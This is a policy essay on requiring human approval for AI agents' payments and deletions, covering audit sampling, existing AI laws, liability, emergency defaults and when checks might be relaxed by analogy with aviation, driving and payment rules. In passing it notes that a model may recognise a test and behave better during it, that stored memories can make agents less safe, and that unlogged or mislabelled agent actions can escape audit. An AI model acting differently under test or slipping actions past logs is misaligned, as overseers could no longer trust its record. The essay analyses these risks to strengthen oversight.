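Incident reports reveal only the breaches that end in harm. The wholesaler's agent takes about 2,400 covered actions a year. If 1% of them lack approval and the agent gets 1% of all covered actions wrong, it will take an unapproved action that is wrong about once every four years. The firm could therefore break the rule for years without having an incident to report.

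Existing reporting duties also concern much larger harms. Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a loss of control that injures someone, but not a fraudulent invoice for 5,000 euros.

Employees are the most likely to know that someone has switched off a checkpoint. The Illinois act protects whistleblowers at AI developers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. In California, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees can also sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Neither law would protect a bookkeeper at the wholesaler. Anonymity wouldn't help her much if only two people in the office handle approvals, so a rule for ordinary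 firms would need to protect her from dismissal.

### What a sample of 300 can find

If a share *p* of covered actions lacks approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* entries contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Rarer breaches need much larger samples:

| Share of actions without approval | Chance of finding one in 50 entries | Chance of finding one in 300 entries | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
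|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 2,995 |

The auditor has to draw the entries at random from the whole period. If all the unapproved actions happened during one week in August, while the usual approver was on holiday, a review of March would find none. A sample of 300 with no breaches makes a breach rate above 1% unlikely, but it doesn't prove full compliance.

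The auditor would need 25 hours to read 300 of the wholesaler's 2,400 entries for the year, at five minutes each. A program could check all 2,400 for a valid signature almost instantly, so the auditor's time is better spent on what a program can't judge, such as whether the approver saw the right invoice.

This arithmetic assumes that every covered action is in the log and under the right heading. Suppose 24 of the year's 2,400 covered actions lacked approval, which is again 1%:

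- If the agent made them through an old bank login that the harness doesn't record, the log contains 2,376 entries, all approved. An auditor who read every one of them would find nothing.
- If the harness mislabelled them as reversible edits, they are somewhere among the agent's 220,000 tool calls for the year. A sample of 300 from all those calls has about a 3% chance of including one. The auditor would need a sample of roughly 26,000 to raise the chance to 95%.

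To find missing entries, the auditor should start from a list that the harness didn't produce, such as the bank statement, and trace each payment back to an approval. The auditor can use the mail server's records and the cloud host's deletion records in the same way. To find mislabelled actions, the auditor can check how the firm classified the agent's 60 tools, which is quicker than reading thousands of calls. For deletions, the auditor also has to confirm that the backups existed when the data was deleted.

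Some mislabelling will be deliberate. EthicAI warned the FSB that firms have an incentive to classify a use of AI as less risky to reduce oversight. It wants someone independent inside the firm to challenge the classification before deployment. Fear of a fine gives firms an incentive to label cautiously, but which incentive is stronger probably depends on how likely they think they are to be caught.

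A regulator can use sampling to find breaches, but a firm shouldn't use it in place of its own approvals. The British data protection regulator took a similar view of automated decisions about people in draft guidance of March 2026. According to EthicAI's summary, human involvement counts as meaningful only if someone reviews every decision before it takes effect.

### Audit laws that already exist

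Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its act, SB 315, requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

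In the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the audit covers only Section 10, which deals mainly with the company's published safety framework and its transparency reports. It does not cover the duties on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole act.

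A framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. That includes the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around oversight. If a developer promised in its framework that a person would approve certain actions by its own agents, the auditor would have to check whether the developer kept that promise, and the state could fine it if it didn't. The same mechanism would suit a rule that lets deployers set their own payment limits in writing. But the act doesn't require such a promise, and it doesn't apply to firms that only use agents.

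California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered AI audits". They must be independent of the companies they audit, and the public can report misconduct. The register doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, described the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. If the enacted definition works the same way, California could add a human-approval rule later and have auditors ready for it.

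A second Californian law, SB 813, creates independent organisations to assess AI systems and models. Senator McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, so a firm that skips human approvals could choose not to be assessed.

The EU's market surveillance system gives regulators stronger powers. National authorities already use it for products such as toys and machinery, and the AI Act extends it to AI. They can demand documents, test an AI system, order corrections and have it withdrawn from the market. Anyone can complain to them about a breach of the Act. But most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the wholesaler's invoice agent isn't one.

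| Existing machinery | Whom it covers | Would it check the wholesaler's approvals? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No, unless another law required the audit |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations and those who choose to use them | Only if the wholesaler volunteered |
| EU market surveillance | Mainly providers and deployers of high-risk AI | No, unless the EU added an approval duty |

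Market surveillance would work best if the duty fell on software suppliers, because an authority could buy a popular agent, tell it to make a payment above the limit and see whether it waited for human approval. It would work less well if the duty fell on millions of deployers, since the authority would have to visit them. Accountants who already audit a firm's books could also check payment approvals, though many small firms are not audited.

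EthicAI told the FSB that few people can judge whether the evidence for a particular use of AI is sufficient. It also pointed out that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't test whether oversight of a specific system works. According to Better Markets' response to the FSB, American bank supervisors excluded generative AI and agents from their guidance on banks' models when they revised it in April 2026.

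### How large a penalty?

A fine has to outweigh what a firm saves by skipping approvals. At 3.70 euros per review, including the cost of the interruption, the wholesaler would save about 8,900 euros a year. If it expected an inspection one year in ten, and the inspector looked only at that year, the fine would have to exceed 89,000 euros. This estimate ignores the losses that approvals would have prevented, some of which the wholesaler would bear itself.

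A firm with 100 similar agents would save 100 times as much, so the fine would have to exceed 8.9 million euros. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one would be more than enough for the wholesaler but possibly too little for the larger firm. The AI Act's maximum for most breaches is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. A lawmaker could also set the fine per unapproved action, and on the same assumptions, anything above 37 euros would remove the saving for a firm of any size.

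### Who pays when the approver is wrong?

If Novak, the wholesaler's purchasing manager, approves a fraudulent invoice for 5,000 euros, the firm initially bears the loss. If her mistake harms an outsider, most legal systems hold the employer liable. Novak could still lose her job, but some legal systems limit what the employer can recover from her. German labour courts, for instance, normally do not make an employee pay if she was only slightly negligent.

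The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and here the nearest human takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Compulsory approval makes this more likely, because a named person will have approved any action that causes a disaster. Blaming a junior employee suits the managers who chose the agent and the company that sold it.

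The firm could partly test whether Novak was careless by showing the request to a few other people who don't know the outcome. If half of all reviewers would have made the same mistake on that screen, its design is mostly at fault. In the approval experiment, volunteers who saw the short description approved 55% of unsafe actions.

Two respondents to the FSB's consultation would place responsibility higher up. Better Markets wants a named senior person to answer for every high-risk use of AI, even if nobody can explain what the system did, and firms to be barred from passing that responsibility to a supplier. EthicAI would name an accountable role for each class of action, so that a firm could find out within minutes who is responsible for, say, supplier payments. It also wants reviewers protected from punishment when they disagree with the system. At the wholesaler, the owner would then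 answer for the payment limit, the approval screen and the time allowed, while Novak would answer only for what a competent person could have noticed under those conditions.

The supplier's share of responsibility usually depends on the contract. IMDA advises deployers to set out security and performance obligations in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A small firm often has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so they won't help the firm.

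Lawmakers should also avoid making an approval a complete defence. If an approval protected the firm and its supplier from every claim, both would want approving to take as little time and effort as possible. An approval should satisfy the regulator that the firm followed the rule, but an injured customer should still be able to argue that the firm was negligent.

### When nobody is available to approve

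IMDA suggests that the harness refuse an action when nobody answers the approval request, and the case for this is strong. If silence counted as consent, the seven or so daily requests that reach the wholesaler outside office hours would go ahead without review, and a fraudster could exploit this by sending the invoice at midnight. The firm could also save money by having nobody on duty.

Refusing an action is dangerous when doing nothing causes harm. Suppose the wholesaler's cold store fails at two in the morning with 30,000 euros of food inside. The agent finds a technician who can come at once for 1,400 euros, but the payment is above the limit and the firm has never written to him. The harness refuses both the message and the payment, nobody answers the phone, and the food spoils. In a hospital or a water plant, the same default could kill people.

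A general exception for emergencies would be easy to abuse, because fraudulent emails nearly always claim to be urgent and an agent may believe them. The exception should depend on a signal that neither the agent nor the sender of an email can produce, such as a reading from the cold store's thermometer. The firm can decide in advance what that signal permits, such as paying up to 2,000 euros to one of three named repair companies, with an immediate alert to the owner and a review the next morning. This exception wouldn't cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, so the harness should also send approval requests to a second and third person before refusing them.

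Blocking an action can also leave a job half done. If the agent has cancelled one delivery and the harness then blocks payment for its replacement, the firm may end up with neither delivery. The harness should get human approval for both steps before the agent takes the first.

A firm that relies on refusal needs people who can take over the work. EthicAI recommends regular drills with the AI switched off, because staff lose skills they no longer use. At the wholesaler, a drill might reveal that no employee knows whom to call about the cold store.

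## When should a mandated human check be relaxed?

A regulator should relax a compulsory check only if the agent has a long record of reliable performance on the same kind of action, somebody other than the deployer has verified that record, and the check returns when the agent starts to fail. Aviation, payment and driving rules already loosen safeguards in roughly this way. Such earned relaxation could gradually raise the payment limit for the hypothetical wholesaler's agent. It can't justify dropping approval where one mistake would ruin the firm, because nobody could run enough trials.

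### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

A passenger jet with two engines can fly on one, but it has to reach an airport before that one fails too. In 1953, American rules set a limit of 60 minutes' flying time from a suitable airport, at the aircraft's speed on one engine. Flights beyond that limit are called ETOPS, for "extended operations". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since lengthened the limit in steps, most of which are described in its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The current engine shutdown rates come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, which covers aircraft designs, and its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), which covers airlines.

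| Maximum time from an airport | Allowed since | Highest shutdown rate for approving the design | Rate above which an airline must investigate | Experience the airline normally needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977 | No fixed rate | 0.05 | Little or none |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 12 months with this aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
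| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |
| 240 minutes, certain regions | 2007 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |

The rates are in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, so 0.02 means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. The manufacturer must show the rate for one aircraft-engine combination across every airline that flies it, normally after at least 250,000 engine-hours. The airline must then show separately that it can maintain and operate that combination.

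The FAA counts engine shutdowns because crashes caused by both engines failing are too rare to count. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 engine-hours contain about five shutdowns, which is enough for a rough estimate. If engines fail independently, the remaining engine would shut down in about one of every 17,000 three-hour diversions. To keep failures independent, airlines must try not to schedule the same work on both engines in one maintenance visit, since a mechanic may repeat a mistake.

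The experience requirement is less firm than the table suggests. The FAA began accepting other evidence of an airline's competence in place of months of flying, and it granted most later approvals through this accelerated route. Starting with the Boeing 777, it also approved new designs that had no service record. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the flaws of its earlier aircraft, fly diversions of the maximum length, and then take the test engine completely apart to look for wear. A mixed route combines most of these tests with 15,000 engine-hours of service.

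In aviation, tests can replace a record of past performance because engineers largely understand why engines fail. Nobody can take an AI model apart after a test and find the faulty part, so a decision to relax human checks has to rely more on the agent's record.

### How an approval is lost

After approval, the FAA (2007) expects the world fleet to stay at or below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, and 0.01 beyond that. If the rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can then issue a binding order that requires repairs or withdraws the approval.

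An airline whose 12-month average engine shutdown rate exceeds its own limit must investigate and report within 30 days. The FAA says it will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate, since the engine's design may be at fault. If the airline's maintenance is to blame, the FAA may shorten the distance it can fly from an airport. The FAA also warns that a single shutdown can push a small fleet's rate far above the limit.

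The rule for individual aircraft is stricter. After an engine shutdown, the airline must keep that aircraft off ETOPS flights until it has dealt with the problem.

### What happened to older teenage drivers

Graduated driver licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. In California, learners under 18 must drive under supervision for at least six months and complete 50 hours of practice. Once they pass the driving test, they may drive alone, but for the first year they generally can't drive between 11 pm and 5 am, or carry passengers under 20 without an older licensed driver in the car. If they cause a second crash or get a second traffic conviction within 12 months, they must drive under supervision again for 30 days. These restrictions end at 18.

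Graduated licensing programmes seem to work for the youngest drivers. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies. In the first year of a programme, 16-year-olds' crash rates typically fell by about 15%, and their injury crash rates by about 21%. These rates are per head of population, so part of the fall probably came from teenagers driving less.

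The evidence on older teenagers is less favourable. In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), Masten, Foss and Marshall compared American states from 1986 to 2007. Where a programme restricted both night driving and passengers, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. For all drivers aged 16 to 19 together, the rate was 3% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

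The cause of the rise is unclear, and other studies have not consistently found such a rise. Some teenagers may have skipped the stages by waiting to get a licence until 18, when most states no longer applied the restrictions. Others may have reached 18 with little practice driving at night or with friends in the car.

Both explanations matter for agents. If a check expires on a fixed date, a deployer can just wait for it to end. An agent that has made only small payments has no record on large ones, however long it has worked.

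### How low fraud buys a higher payment limit

Besides exempting small payments from strong customer authentication, the EU lets payment providers with little fraud skip it for larger remote payments. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) sets these limits:

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
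| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Raising the card limit from 250 to 500 euros therefore requires a fraud rate six times lower. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, Britain's copy of the EU rules, also requires the provider to analyse each payment as it happens and find no warning signs.

The provider calculates its fraud rate for each type of remote payment by dividing the value of unauthorised or fraudulent payments by the value of all remote payments of that type. Fraud counts even if someone recovers the money. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the calculation covers a rolling 90 days and that a provider must have a low enough rate from the first day it uses the exemption. Each provider qualifies on its own rate, regardless of the rates of others involved in the payment.

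A provider must stop using the exemption for a band if its rate there stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters. It can resume only after a quarter at or below the limit. Auditors must check the provider's figures every year.

One weakness is that the fraud rate combines authenticated and exempt payments. Suppose a provider authenticates 90% of its card payments by value and loses 0.02% of that value to fraud, but loses 0.5% of the exempt 10%. Its overall rate is 0.068%, well within the limit for 100-euro payments, although the fraud rate is 25 times as high on exempt payments. A rule for agents should use a separate error rate for unreviewed actions.

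### The parts they share

| | ETOPS | California's driving licence | EU fraud-rate exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Practice, a test, crashes and convictions | Fraud as a share of payment value |
| Exposure | Normally 250,000 engine-hours | Six months supervised, then a year restricted | All remote payments of one type over 90 days |
| Judge | The FAA | The state | The provider, checked by auditors and regulators |
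| Steps | 60 minutes to 240 and beyond | Supervised, restricted, unrestricted | 100, 250 and 500 euros |
| Return to stricter rules | Mostly at the FAA's discretion | Supervision for 30 days after a second crash or conviction | Automatic after two bad quarters |

ETOPS has the best measure but the weakest process for reinstating a relaxed check. The FAA's caution about withdrawing an approval is reasonable, because doing so can ground an airline's routes over a problem the airline may not have caused. Restoring human approval of an agent's payments takes the wholesaler a few minutes a day, so a false alarm does little harm, and reinstating the check automatically makes more sense for agents than for airlines.

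The FAA's double approval would also suit agents. An agent's supplier could show that a particular version is reliable across all customers, and each deployer could show that its own tools, supplier records and backups are in order.

### Thirty thousand clean payments

As with the audit samples, if an agent gets a share *p* of its payments wrong and each payment is independent of the others, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the agent has made *n* payments without an error, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. For small *p*, the limit works out as follows:

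(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean payments, the true error rate could still plausibly be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The wholesaler's agent makes three payments above 1,000 euros a day, or about 660 a year:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean payments needed | Time for the wholesaler | Time for 100 similar firms together |
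|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 months | 1 working day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.5 years | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 45 years | 5 to 6 months |

A good agent can fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 payments. A regulator could instead allow one error and require about 47,000 payments, provided it sets this rule in advance. A poor agent can also pass by luck. If 20 deployers each test an agent whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, on average one will have no errors. Deployers should therefore have to report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

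The approval test from earlier in this reference turns such a record into a payment limit. A review costs the wholesaler 3.70 euros, including the interruption, and stops an assumed 60% of mistakes. Approval is then worthwhile for any unrecoverable payment above 3.70 ÷ (0.6 × *p*). With the cautious value of 3/*n* for *p*, this comes to about 2 euros for every clean payment on record:

| Clean payments | Highest plausible error rate | Payment limit the record supports |
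|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 617 euros |
| 660 (one year) | 0.45% | 1,357 euros |
| 1,980 (three years) | 0.15% | 4,070 euros |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 61,667 euros |

By this calculation, justifying even the wholesaler's present limit of 1,000 euros would take nearly 500 payments without an error, or about nine months. Few firms would wait that long before choosing a limit, and they may have good reasons to expect fewer errors than this cautious calculation allows. But a regulator could use it to assess whether one summer without errors justifies a limit of 20,000 euros.

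### Why agents strain the arithmetic

An engine does much the same thing on every flight, and nobody is trying to trick it. The 3/*n* calculation similarly assumes that future payments will resemble past ones and that errors are independent of each other.

Agents' errors often come in groups. Suppose the wholesaler's 3,000 clean payments went to 100 suppliers, and the agent either always reads a supplier's invoices correctly or never does. The record then contains only 100 independent trials, and the true error rate for a new supplier could be 3%, not 0.1%. Pooling records across firms also helps less than you would expect from the table, because a hundred copies of an agent running on the same model may all pay the same fraudulent invoice on the same day.

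Work also varies more than flying does. If 2,900 of the 3,000 payments were below 5,000 euros, the record is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a payment of 40,000. The check should therefore be relaxed only for the kind and size of action that the record covers.

Relaxing a check can change the risk. A fraudster who learns that the wholesaler no longer reviews payments below 4,000 euros will send an invoice for 3,900. The clean record dates from when a person would have reviewed that invoice. Payment providers face the same problem, which is a good reason for the EU to keep measuring fraud over the latest 90 days instead of relying on an old record.

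A model may recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that the Singapore Consensus of 2026 treats as a research priority. If an agent can tell a trial period from ordinary work, its good behaviour in the trial is weak evidence that the check can be relaxed. The agent should therefore face the same screens, tools and requests in both.

The most common mistake will probably be to assume that every approved payment was correct. If a reviewer stops only a share *q* of wrong payments, it takes about 3/(*p* × *q*) payments without a refusal to rule out an error rate of *p*. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 50,000 approved payments if the reviewer stops 60% of wrong ones. It means about 176,000 if the reviewer stops 17%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked early in a session.

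A sounder record would use evidence from outside the approval screen. The wholesaler could count a payment as correct once the bank statement matches the order, the goods have arrived, and 90 days have passed without a dispute. A wrong payment that the reviewer stopped should count as a failure, because the agent would have made it without the review. Such a record takes longer to build and still misses fraud that nobody discovers.

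### Testing again after a model update

An ETOPS approval covers one combination of aircraft and engine in a listed configuration, and the airline must control which parts it installs. For an agent, the equivalent configuration includes the model, its instructions, its tools and anything it remembers between sessions. Its memory can change without anyone installing an update, and researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have shown that some stored experiences can make an agent behave less safely.

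Restarting the count after every new model would make it nearly impossible for a small firm to earn a relaxed check. If the supplier changes the model every four months, the wholesaler's agent makes about 220 large payments with each version. That record supports a limit of only 450 euros, less than the firm allows now. Two hundred similar customers would together make 44,000 such payments in that time, so the supplier would have to collect the record from all of them.

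Ignoring the update would be worse, because a model that is better on average may make mistakes its predecessor never made. A workable compromise might run like this:

1. The supplier gives the new version a fixed identity and lists what has changed.
2. The supplier or the deployer runs it on stored requests, including every past mistake and known attack, with real payments switched off.
3. An independent assessor compares the results with verified outcomes, rather than with what reviewers approved.
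4. The deployer restores the earlier, stricter limit while the new version does live work.
5. The limit rises again in steps, faster than the first time if the new results match the old ones.

The mixed route for aircraft is a precedent for the last step, since extensive tests cut the required service record from 250,000 engine-hours to 15,000. There is no evidence yet that a similar reduction would be right for agents. An agent tested on stored invoices can't get replies to its questions, and the next attack may not resemble any of those invoices. If the supplier has trained the new model on the stored requests, good results on them mean very little.

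Retesting must also be cheap enough that firms don't postpone security updates to protect a relaxed limit. Reviewing two extra payments a day for a month would cost the wholesaler about 160 euros, but losing the relaxation for four years would give it a strong reason to keep an old, vulnerable version.

### Trust grows faster than evidence

Users already relax approval without any such record. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more. Many of them seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the work. This switch can be sensible for code, which a developer can usually restore, but not for bank transfers.

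These figures measure what users chose to do, not how often the agent was right. A user may stop checking because the agent has proved reliable, because the prompts are tiresome, or because a deadline is close, and the data don't distinguish between these reasons. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' familiarity with an agent and trust in it affect how closely they check it. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

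Some researchers are building systems that use people's decisions to learn when an agent should ask for input. Salerno and colleagues describe one, Hedwig, which adjusts how often a coding agent asks, based on developers' past decisions and feedback. This may suit a developer's own project, where mistakes mostly harm the developer. Where human checks are mandatory, however, a careless reviewer could train the software to ask less often.

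People's impressions of AI tools can also be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, AI tools slowed down experienced developers who believed they were working faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so they may no longer slow developers down. Still, the developers' misjudgment is a reason not to accept "we've used it for a year and it's fine" as proof.

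### Should every check be open to relaxation?

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus argues that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If an agent proves reliable, its deployer can relax the approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The report says developers should supply performance data to inform that decision instead of fixing the level of autonomy once. Amazon Web Services recommends a similar progression, with an automatic reduction in autonomy after a security event.

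Unlike a fixed rule, this gives suppliers a reason to make agents more reliable and to measure their reliability. It also frees reviewers from requests that no longer need review. If the wholesaler's agent made one wrong payment in 10,000, reviewing a payment of 1,500 euros would save 9 cents on average and cost 3.70 euros.

But the companion report doesn't specify how many clean actions are enough or which checks, if any, should stay regardless of the record. For catastrophic actions, a long enough record may be impractical to collect. Suppose deleting the wrong archive would cost the wholesaler 5 million euros. On the same assumptions as before, a 3.70 euro check remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 1 in 800,000. Showing that would take 2.4 million clean deletions, or about 3,700 years even at three a day. An agent might propose deleting a whole archive only once a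 year, in which case dropping the check would save the firm 3.70 euros a year.

The best argument for permanent checks on rare, catastrophic actions is that these actions build up almost no track record, and relaxing approval for them saves almost no work. Frequent, low-stakes actions build up a record quickly, and a lot of work is saved when they no longer need approval.

Even a long safety record may not cover the risk that a check guards against. In 2007 the FAA extended many ETOPS rules to passenger jets with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators and manufacturers objected that 35 years of experience showed such rules to be unnecessary. The FAA replied that flying conditions had changed, with more polar flights and fewer remote airports to land at. A record of engine reliability also doesn't measure the risk of fires, medical emergencies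 or loss of cabin pressure. Boeing counted 73 losses of cabin pressure during cruise between 1980 and 2000, 33 of them on aircraft with more than two engines. The FAA did accept the operators' record where it was relevant, and exempted these aircraft from the extra engine maintenance.

A permanent check can also fail, because people stop looking for something they never see. If the agent proposes a catastrophic deletion once in 20 years, the employee who receives the request may approve it out of habit. The firm would have to plant test requests to keep the check useful, and it should add protections that don't depend on attention, such as a 30-day delay before any archive is deleted.

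The hardest cases are actions that are both frequent and potentially catastrophic, such as switching parts of an electricity grid. Having to approve each one causes delay and fatigue every day, so operators will want to relax the requirement, and a long clean record will make that look safe. A regulator could let the agent act alone within limits enforced by ordinary software, for example on circuits that serve a few hundred homes, and still require a person to approve any switching that could black out a city.
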